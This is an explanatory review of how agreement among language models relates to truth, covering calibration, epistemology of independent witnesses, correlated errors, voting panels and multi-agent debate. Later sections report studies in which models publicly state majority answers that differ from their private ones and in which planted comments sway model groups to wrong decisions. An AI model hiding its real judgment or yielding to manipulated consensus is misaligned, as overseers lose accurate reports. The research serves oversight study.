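RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also made the model more coherent, although it didn't reward coherence. When repeated runs give different answers to the same question, the confidences in those answers should add up to no more than 1. After RLCR, the totals came close to meeting this limit on the training task. On other tests they still exceeded 1, but by less than after training on correctness alone.

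### Which differences should training remove?

Training for consistency can still be justified. If a user's opinion carries no information, a model that changes its answer because the user says "I think it's B" has a fault we can identify without knowing the correct answer. In 2024, Chua and co-authors tested a remedy called bias-augmented consistency training, which trains a model to give the same responses to questions with a misleading cue as it gave without one. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on one type of cue reduced that cue's influence by 86% on new tasks and the influence of other types by 37% on average.

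Training a model to agree with itself can preserve its uncertainty, depending on which responses it learns to copy. Suppose that when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion, a model answers A 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and other answers 25%. When the prompt includes the opinion, it answers B 80% of the time. If the developer trains the model on a representative sample of its responses to the prompt without the opinion, it should return to the original percentages. If the developer keeps only the most common response, the model learns to answer A every time. Both trained models ignore the user's opinion, but only the first model's answers still show that it is unsure.

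Andrews proposes a more general form of consistency training. The training penalty would be the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against the model's probabilities, with similar penalties for contradictory choices. A second model could search for questions that expose contradictions. Andrews reports no training experiments and says that coherence is not enough by itself. A coherent dogmatist, for example, would incur no penalty. Andrews also cites work in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced contradictions without targeting them, as RLCR did. It is less certain that reducing contradictions improves accuracy. Adding a consistency penalty to Yuan and colleagues' supervisor, which also learned from outcomes, did not significantly change its accuracy.

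This proposal treats conflicting answers to differently worded questions as violations. In the clinic example, training could remove the penalty by moving both answers, 0.9 and 0.3, to 0.6. This could happen whether the model had learned to weigh the symptoms properly or only to match its answers. A developer needs cases with known outcomes to tell which it had learned.

Inconsistent choices are sometimes a reasonable response to thin evidence. In Hill's example, one urn is known from two draws and another from a million. Someone may prefer to bet on the better-known urn whether the winning colour is black or white. No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences, so the strictest of Andrews' penalties would train them away. Andrews notes that some people might want this kind of caution in a system that faces genuine uncertainty, and points to weaker standards of rationality that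 would permit it.

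## How much does agreement between different models prove?

If a model repeats the same misconception in every run, neither voting across its answers nor training for agreement will remove it. Developers therefore often ask several different models and trust the answer they share. Courts reason similarly when several witnesses tell the same story, and philosophers have worked out what must be true of the witnesses for this reasoning to be sound.

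### Witnesses who tell the same story

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses can make a story very probable if they tell it independently. A witness could tell any of a huge number of false stories, so two witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one by chance.

Suppose one of 100 people committed a crime. Each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. When one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith did it rises from 1% to 10%. A second witness who independently names him raises it to 55%, and a third to 93%. The probability rises this quickly because the witnesses, though usually wrong, rarely name the same wrong person. Wang and colleagues relied on the same idea when they proposed voting among samples from one model.

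Lewis thought each witness needed at least a little credibility. In 1985, Laurence BonJour argued that they need none, as long as they are independent and agree. He was defending coherentism, the view that our beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, even if no single belief has any support of its own.

Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson later proved that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence. Olsson sets out the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A is true. If each report is worthless alone, it is equally likely whether A is true or false. Independence means that once we know whether A is true, one report tells us nothing more about the other. The probability of both reports is then

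P(E₁ and E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A)

if A is true, and the same product with "not A" in place of A if it is false. Because the factors are equal, so are the products, and the two reports together leave the probability of A where it was. In the example, witnesses who name the culprit only 1% of the time are picking at random, and any number of them could name Smith without making his guilt more likely.

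AI models usually meet Lewis's condition, since they do better than chance on most questions. Independence is much harder to establish.

### Do stories that fit together better have a better chance of being true?

In this debate, "coherence" means how strongly statements support one another, not whether a single probability distribution could have produced them. "Mutual support" is a less confusing name for it.

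Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that more mutual support can make a set of statements less likely to be true. Suppose we hear that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly. These two statements fit together badly until we add that Tweety is a penguin. But the three statements can't be more probable than the first two alone, because all three are true only if the first two are.

Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this comparison ignores the evidence. If a third witness reports that Tweety is a penguin, that report is new information and can make the whole story more probable than the shorter one was before the report. Their reply doesn't apply when nobody has reported a penguin. A language model that invents an explanation to reconcile two documents makes the story fit together better without adding any evidence for it.

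Bovens and Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure of how well reports support each other can guarantee that a set of reports that scores higher is more likely to be true. This holds even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible, and other things are equal.

An example in the style of Bovens and Hartmann shows why. A burglary story and a fraud story each consist of three statements, and each story has a 10% chance of being entirely true before any witness reports. In the burglary story, there is a 70% chance that all three statements are false and a 20% chance that exactly one is false. In the fraud story, there is an 85% chance that exactly two are false and a 5% chance that exactly one is false. Three independent witnesses then report the three statements of each story.

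| How much likelier a report is if it is true | Burglary story entirely true | Fraud story entirely true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 35% | 30% |
| 10 times | 83% | 88% |

The burglary story is more probable if the witnesses are weak, and the fraud story is more probable if they are strong. A measure based only on the statements' content ranks the stories the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

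Agreement can still count as evidence under these theorems. If witnesses are independent and individually credible, a second report of the same claim always makes it more probable. The theorems do rule out a general rule for judging how probable a story is from how well its parts fit together when the reliability of the sources is unknown.

Huemer, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, defends coherentists against both his own earlier proof and the later theorems, although he still doesn't find their view plausible. He rejects the assumption that mutual support depends only on content. A second witness who says the same thing as the first adds support, but the first witness saying it again does not, even though the content is the same in both cases. He also argues that other things are equal only if each statement starts with the same probability in both stories. This condition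 would exclude the example, because statements in the burglary story have an average probability of 23%, compared with 42% in the fraud story.

Huemer also loosens the definition of independence. Two witnesses might each say yes half the time whether or not a claim is true, but match more often when it is true. Their agreement is then evidence for the claim, even though neither report is evidence alone. One drawback is that if both witnesses fail to assert the claim, this also counts as evidence for it. Huemer avoids this by changing the definition of a worthless witness as well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Olsson objects that such repairs give up the standard meaning of independence, and that holding more and more things equal could make the coherentist's claim true by definition.

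Everyone in this dispute accepts that we need to know where the reports came from, and that is the useful point for AI models. We can't learn it from a list of matching answers.

### Five models that agree

Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question, and all say yes. Each is right 80% of the time, and before asking them we considered both answers equally likely. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of yes are

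0.8⁵ / 0.2⁵ = 1,024 to 1

Now suppose there is a one-in-two chance that all five repeat a single shared source, such as one web page, which is itself right 80% of the time. Otherwise they are independent. The odds become

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 5.6 to 1

The probability of yes drops from 99.9% to 85%. One model alone would have given 80%, so the other four add only five percentage points.

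Agreement between models makes it more likely that they share a source. Models that repeat one source always agree, while five independent models would all agree only about a third of the time. Seeing all five agree therefore raises the probability of a shared source from 50% to 75%. The effect grows with the number of models, as the table of odds shows.

| Models that all say yes | Independent | 1-in-100 chance of a shared source | 1-in-2 chance of a shared source |
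|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 143 | 5.6 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 57 | 4.5 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even a 1% chance that the models share a source removes most of the evidence that five matching answers would otherwise provide. After a certain number of models agree, each further match makes the answer less certain, because some of the models would have disagreed by then if they were independent.

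In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found the same effect in police line-ups. They assume, based on experiments, that a witness at a fair line-up has a 52% chance of picking the suspect if he is guilty and a 13% chance if he is innocent. In a badly run line-up, such as one where only the suspect matches the description, each witness has a 90% chance of picking him whether or not he is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are like this and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59% with ten. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is faulty, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

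Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law. If all the judges of the Sanhedrin, a court with 23 members in ordinary capital cases, found a defendant guilty, the defendant went free.

The line-up is an extreme case because a fault affects all the witnesses and makes their answers uninformative about guilt. Gunn and colleagues note that if answers from a faulty procedure still carry some information, confidence first falls and then rises again as more matching answers arrive.

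Unexpected unanimity can also be harmless, because the question may just have been easy. Suppose five models answer 100 questions with four options each. They always get the same 75 right and guess at random on the other 25, so each is right about 81% of the time. Although they have trouble with the same questions, all five will rarely guess the same wrong option, so when all five agree, the odds that they are right are about 1,000 to 1. To know what agreement is worth, we therefore need to know how often models that are wrong give the same wrong answer.

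### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

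Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave matching answers more often. More accurate models also did, even across companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two models could match more than a third of the time without sharing any training data, just as two students might fall for the same trick question. But a shared mistake still hurts someone relying on a vote, whatever caused it.

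Shared mistakes also distort evaluations that use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones, so it overrates models weaker than itself. In their simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but 20 rejections in this market are weaker evidence of that than 20 independent opinions would be.

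When models share mistakes, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A vote among all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

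Majority voting is useful for someone who doesn't know which model is best. In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the average model was right only 75% of the time, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Their conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. However, if 15 models with the same accuracies had made errors independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

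The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and treats this as evidence that the group "knows" the answers. If fifteen models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7%. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what the models know, and it doesn't help identify which model is right on a given question.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

A common way to summarize shared errors is the effective number of votes. Suppose N models have errors with the same variance σ², and any two of their errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

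σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

For n independent models, it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent votes. As N grows, this approaches 1/r, so a panel whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 can never be worth more than two votes.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine models that labelled 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. One shared bias was choosing the label "contradiction" too often, which accounted for about half of the mistakes on those 51 items.

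Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models 529 Fermi problems. These ask for rough estimates of quantities nobody can look up, such as how much coffee conference participants drank. Averaging is more likely to help here than on multiple-choice questions, because one estimate may be ten times too high and another ten times too low, so the errors can cancel out.

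They split each error into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its typical error on this question + the random error of this run

Averaging many runs of one model removes only the random part of its error. For the median model, the typical error on each question accounted for 91% of the variation in errors, so averaging 30 runs reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Runs that were independent and unbiased on every question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Different models also shared much of their error. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the change occurring at around one or two million.

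The table shows what these correlations imply for panels of different sizes.

| Panel | Correlation of errors | 5 votes | 9 votes | 30 votes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 5 | 9 | 30 | No limit |
| Kohli's nine models | 0.391 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.43 | 2.56 |
| Different models on Fermi problems | 0.591 | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| One model on Fermi problems | 0.906 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

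Asking different models was better than asking one model repeatedly, but even 30 different models together were worth less than two independent ones would have been. The models in the Fermi study had at most 72 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

The effective number of votes describes how accurate an average is, but it can be badly misleading about how reliable a unanimous answer is. In the example where five models guess on the same 25 hard questions, their errors have a correlation of about 0.69, which gives 1.3 effective votes, yet the odds that a unanimous answer is right are about 1,000 to 1. For the five models with a 1-in-100 chance of a shared source, the correlation is only 0.01, which gives 4.8 effective votes, but the odds that a unanimous answer is right are just 143 to 1. A rare failure that affects every model at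 once hardly changes the correlation, but it accounts for most of the cases where all of them are wrong.

### Choosing models that differ

If shared errors are the problem, the obvious remedy is to build a panel from models that are as different as possible. People often do this by choosing models from different companies. The gain may be small, because how often two models are wrong together also depends on how often each is wrong. If two models accept false claims at rates of p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between these errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

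p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, and about 2.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to compare pairs from 15 open models. They use probes to read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activations. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, the correlation was again lower for different families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

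The Fermi study supports the same conclusion. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 combinations was significantly better than the single most accurate model. The accuracy of a five-model mixture depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were, and hardly at all on the correlation between their errors.

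Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better measure of difference than the company's name. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' responses together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is one text followed by the other, the distance between them is

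(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance between two identical texts is close to zero because the second copy adds almost nothing to the compressed file. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the order of the characters and measured again, which let them remove the part of the distance that came from length and common characters. The remaining distance depends on how the models arrange their text.

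Models that were further apart on the compression measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Models whose responses differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers after adjusting for the compression measure.

Tieman and Markou also selected panels of five on this basis and compared them with panels of equally accurate models. By majority vote, the selected panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority. This is a gain for a method that needs no answer key, but it removes only about one wrong answer in ten. When four matching votes were required instead of three, the selected panels left more questions unanswered, and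 their answers were no more accurate.

### Looking for errors that two models share

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find shared errors after the models had agreed. They used probes to read the models' activations instead of relying on written answers, which reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of this reduction came from the probes being more accurate than the written answers. The probes' errors were at least as correlated between models as the errors in the written answers.

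Consistency checks can prove that some shared errors exist. Suppose two models judge two opposite statements, that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, and we can tell without comparing the numbers. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the error stays hidden. If both models accept the false statement in 10 such pairs, and also accept the true one in 6 of them, the check finds 6 shared errors and misses 4.

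Training for consistency makes checking for contradictions less useful. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on both statements of each pair, contradictions revealed between 5% and 77% of the shared errors, depending on the data and the type of probe. When they trained the probes on only one statement of each pair, the range was 20% to 98%. Projection weakens Kato's certificates in the same way.

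To find the errors that leave no contradiction, the researchers trained a classifier on both models' activations to pick out false claims among those that both had accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new data, where 0.5 is chance, and in some cases it did worse than chance. The activations of a single model worked as well as those of both, and a probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones did better, at 0.90. So the classifier had apparently found general signs that a claim was false, which a better probe could find more easily, rather than any special trace of shared error.

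A simpler method, which needs no extra training, is to measure how close each claim came to being rejected. On average, about 10% of the claims that both probes accepted were false. Among the tenth of accepted claims closest to the threshold, 23% were false. Someone who can review only a few of these claims would find more errors by starting with those closest to the threshold than by choosing at random, but would still miss most of the shared errors.

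### When agreement is strong evidence

The most direct way to measure how much unanimity proves is to count how often unanimous answers to similar questions have been right. In the Colombian study, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so at least 95% of the unanimous answers were correct. If the models had made errors independently, the odds that a unanimous answer was correct would have been millions to one, but odds of at least 19 to 1 are still useful. On the 205 questions that only some models got right, even the best model was right only 88% of the time.

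Of the five questions that every model got wrong, one required a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree, and two had a right answer such as "both" or "none of the above". A lawyer could be suspicious of such questions before seeing any answers. Unanimity was a weaker sign of correctness in Kohli's data, where every model was right on 290 items and every model was wrong on 51. A unanimous label could therefore have been right as little as 85% of the time, which is close to the odds of 5.6 to 1 in the example with a shared source.

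Agreement is also more convincing when there are many ways to be wrong. Two models both answering yes is weaker evidence than two both calculating 68.4 grams, provided no common mistake leads to that number. Agreement on unimportant details can help for the same reason. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the proof against BonJour does not apply to witnesses who agree on incidental details. If two strangers both mention that the burglar wore odd socks, they probably both saw him. This argument is riskier for language models, because a matching detail may instead be a sign that both learned it from the same web page.

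Above all, the judgments should rest on separate evidence, which they don't if the models have read one another's answers or the same report. Suppose five models say that an infection is bacterial, and there is a 50% chance that they all relied on the same source. If a sixth model agrees, and would share any source the others share, the odds that the infection is bacterial fall from 5.6 to 1 to 5.3 to 1. If the agreement came instead from a laboratory test that is right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the models', the odds would rise to about 22 to 1. The test is no more accurate than any of the models, but it adds more evidence because it can be right when they are all wrong.

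## Does debate between models settle disagreement or only remove it?

Agreement is stronger evidence when models reach it separately. Debate removes that separation by having models read one another's answers, so that good arguments might correct bad ones. If this works, the group ends up with fewer errors as well as less disagreement. But researchers use "debate" for two different procedures, and only one of them is designed to produce agreement.

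### Opponents and colleagues

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater gains by pointing out what the other has left out, so the judge doesn't have to think of the passport herself. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

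The game is zero-sum, so once the debaters have given different answers, neither can gain by accepting the other's. If Alice had dropped Alaska halfway through and suggested Hawaii, she would have lost. The judge therefore always hears the case against each answer.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and updates its own, and this step can be repeated. The researchers call the instruction to update a "consensus prompt". With three copies of an early ChatGPT model and two rounds, accuracy on 100 school maths problems was 85%, compared with 77% for a single copy and 81% for a majority vote. On arithmetic, debate reached 82% and a vote 69%. Sometimes the group found the right answer even though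 every copy had started out wrong, whereas a vote can't select an answer that no copy gave.

Du and colleagues also noticed that the copies tended to give different answers when the model was unsure, before quickly settling on one. The shared answer was more accurate on average, but when it was wrong, the copies still confidently affirmed it. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

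### One round among seven judges

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how quickly disagreement disappears in this second kind of debate. Seven models from different companies, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct. They first judged alone. In each of three more rounds, each model saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and then judged the same code again. Running the code on a full set of tests showed which verdicts were right.

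The table covers the 291 solutions with readable verdicts from all seven judges in every round.

| | Before debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority verdict | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Individual verdicts that changed | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Votes of 4 to 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

After one round, almost every panel was unanimous, but debate had corrected only two majority verdicts. When judges changed their verdicts, 96.3% of the changes were towards the majority they had just seen. The average judge became more accurate because most dissenters had opposed a correct majority. But those dissenters were already outvoted, so the panel gained almost nothing when they changed their minds.

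Before debate, the judges' majority verdict was wrong on 24 of the 291 solutions, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of those 24. By the third round, the majority was wrong on 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. Shu concludes that debate erased the signal that had marked two thirds of the errors. But dissent was a weak signal of error in these solutions. Before debate, 9% of split verdicts were wrong (16 of 176), compared with 7% of unanimous ones (8 of about 115). Reviewing every split verdict would have meant reading most of the solutions to find two thirds of the errors.

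Narrow votes were much more informative, but most of them are missing from the table. Over all 600 solutions, the majority was wrong on 35% of the 4–3 votes and 14.5% of the others. Shu dropped a solution as soon as one judge failed to give a readable verdict, which happened most often on code the judges disagreed about. Of the 277 solutions dropped in the first round, 31% had started with a 4–3 vote, compared with 4% of those that stayed. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 failures. Without that judge, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3%, but this check covers only 298 solutions and doesn't show what debate does to the hardest cases.

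### A second look without peers

Seven judges might agree after reading each other's arguments because the arguments are good. To test this, Shu repeated the first round with some or all of the peer information removed or replaced. The results cover the 280 solutions with readable verdicts under every condition.

| What each judge saw before judging again | Unanimous panels | Share of debate's effect |
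|---|---|---|
| (First verdicts, before any second look) | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts with generic reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| Nothing from other judges | 83.6% | 80% |
| The real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 92% |
| The real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the agreement appeared when judges took a second look without any information about the other judges. Some of the original disagreement was therefore probably careless error, and losing it does less harm than losing a considered objection. The random verdicts were unrelated to the code, yet 89.5% of the changes they caused were towards the random majority. Adding the real reasons to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points, but the excerpts were short, and fuller arguments might have had more influence.

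*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction using five copies of GPT-4o. On multiple-choice questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of the answers changed when the researchers asked the model to reconsider without showing it any other answers. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the model saw its peers' answers without their reasons. These 960 switches included 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 changes from one wrong answer to another, so it would be a mistake to count them all as harmful conformity.

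However, the corrections didn't make the group's majority vote more accurate. Over all 4,900 questions, it was right 77.35% of the time both after a private second look and after a debate with full reasoning. The majority was right only after debate on 107 questions, and only after the second look on another 107. Debate also used 57% more text than the second look.

### Why an outside check lost its effect

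Shu also tested a safeguard that replaces one judge's vote with the result of running the code on a fifth of the tests. On a panel of seven judges, one vote can change the majority only if the panel is split 4 to 3. Replacing each judge in turn on 291 solutions gives 2,037 replacements. Before debate, 8 of them changed the panel's verdict, all for the better, but after one round of debate none did.

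The 8 changes came from only two solutions, each with four majority judges who could be replaced. The safeguard therefore had little effect even before debate, and the result mostly follows from how votes are counted. Letting the check overrule the panel on any solution after the debate didn't work either. It changed three verdicts and was right about one, because code can pass a fifth of the tests and still fail the rest. When Shu let it overrule only narrow votes before the debate, both of its changes were right. These numbers are tiny, but they support running the check before the debate, while the votes still show where it is likely to help.

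### Who convinced whom

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with private reflection over the same number of rounds. Each group consisted of three copies of one small open model. The first three rows of the table describe groups, and the last two describe individual changes of answer.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with a vote before debate (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
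| Unanimous wrong answers compared with reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Initial majority's answer won | 76% | 73% | 83% |
| Changes settled before the model wrote any reasoning: debate | 65% | 52% | 49% |
| Changes settled before the model wrote any reasoning: reflection | 22% | 35% | 13% |

The third row covers groups that started with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous. The initial majority's answer won 73% to 83% of the time, but it would have won 67% of the time even if all three copies had adopted the answer of one member picked at random.

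Random copying is a useful comparison because it produces agreement without persuasion. Suppose two of three models are right, and all three then adopt the answer of one model chosen at random. The average share of right answers is still two thirds, but the group is now unanimous and has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, whereas a majority vote before the copying would have given the right answer. Batra and colleagues cite 2025 work by Choi and co-authors, which found that debate alone does not raise expected correctness and that voting explains most of the reported gains.

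In a longer run, about 94% to 99% of the groups that initially disagreed were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36% under private reflection. The debating copies' errors became so correlated that three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, while three reflecting copies were worth 1.70 to 2.10. Reflection produced far less agreement here than in Shu's experiment, where judges had only two verdicts to choose from, mostly on easy cases. The groups here had all started out divided and often had more options.

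The last two rows come from interrupting a model after it had read its peers' messages but before it had written anything. About half to two thirds of the changes in debate were already settled by then, so the explanation the model goes on to write may tell us little about why it changed its answer. Reading a peer's reasons did matter, though. On Qwen, a peer's reasoning without the final answer influenced the model about twice as much as the answer alone. This seems to conflict with Shu's result, but Shu measured how many panels became unanimous, and little disagreement was left for the reasons to remove.

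### Dissent that stays private

A group can also appear to agree because its members don't state their disagreement. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked each model for a public statement and, in a separate query, a private answer. They count dissent as withheld when a model that privately disagreed with the majority publicly states the majority's answer.

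Their mathematical model shows when a correct minority can win. Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and a small share Z has the right answer. Each member of this minority withholds it with probability c, and then adopts the majority's answer privately as well with probability a. The minority therefore loses a share ca of its members. Those who speak up make others reconsider, and γ is the resulting net rate of correction. After one round, the minority's share is

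Z × (1 − ca + (1 − c)γ)

It grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means that

c < γ/(γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. The minority grows by 5% per round if members withhold dissent half the time, but shrinks by 6% if they withhold it 60% of the time. Speaking up helps only if reconsideration leads to the right answer more often than to a wrong one. Otherwise γ is zero or negative, and the minority won't grow even if members never withhold dissent.

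In experiments with nine models, each member of a group received different clues, and the group could find the right answer only by sharing them. Discussion helped less the further the withholding of dissent rose above the threshold. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks but was unclear on a third. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. When the researchers forced models to withhold all dissent, discussion brought almost no gain. Forcing models to state all their dissent helped only GPT-4o mini, because the other three models in that test already gave the same answers in public and in private.

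Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less often, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily and mainly shared clues that supported their own answers. GPT-4o mini was weaker but gained more from discussion because it shared more of the decisive clues. The private answers are only a measurement, as Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge, and may not reveal anything that should be called a belief.

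A false impression of agreement can change a model's decision. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues gave groups of four models 480 workplace and policy decisions, then showed them vague comments, written by the researchers, that hinted at support for a wrong option. Accuracy fell by 13 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. In 10% to 47% of the scenarios, at least three of the four models had been right in private but at most one was still right in public.

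Showing the models each other's private decisions restored between 62% and 100% of the right answers they had abandoned. This suggests that private answers are worth recording before a discussion. The recovery doesn't show that the models had started to judge for themselves, because most of the private decisions were right and a model that simply followed the majority would also have recovered.

### When participants know different things

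Discussion is more useful when each participant has evidence the others lack. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system of three copies of GPT-5.4 mini that forecast events from prediction markets. All three copies read the most relevant half of the documents, and each read a separate share of the rest. They then exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but never their probabilities, and the system averaged their final forecasts.

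The table gives Brier scores for two sets of questions. The forecasts have no later correction for overconfidence.

| Method | PolyGym (250 questions) | FutureX (231 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, probabilities shared | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same documents, only arguments shared | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Divided documents, only arguments shared | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| The base rate for every question | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

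Li and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to dividing the documents, which accounts for nearly all of the gain on FutureX. But on PolyGym, nearly all of the gain comes from hiding the probabilities, and dividing the documents as well adds almost nothing. Ordinary debate over the same documents did worse on both sets of questions than giving every question the base rate, although a real forecaster wouldn't know the exact base rate in advance.

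The discussion may have contributed little. On PolyGym, averaging the three copies' forecasts from their divided documents before discussion scored 0.1698. Discussion improved the score to 0.1647, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dividing the documents did preserve some useful disagreement, as the forecasts converged much less than when all the copies had read the same documents. In that case, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of the spread between their forecasts, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated.

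### Does a judge learn from opponents?

In debates before a judge, it also matters whether some participants have evidence that others lack. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that earlier studies found gains from debate when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, and smaller gains when the judge could read it too. Their own experiments test the harder case, where the judge sees everything. A strong model solves a coding or logic problem, another copy of it criticizes the solution, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right.

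The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of checking them. Each pair met both conditions or neither, so we can't tell from this study which one matters more. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

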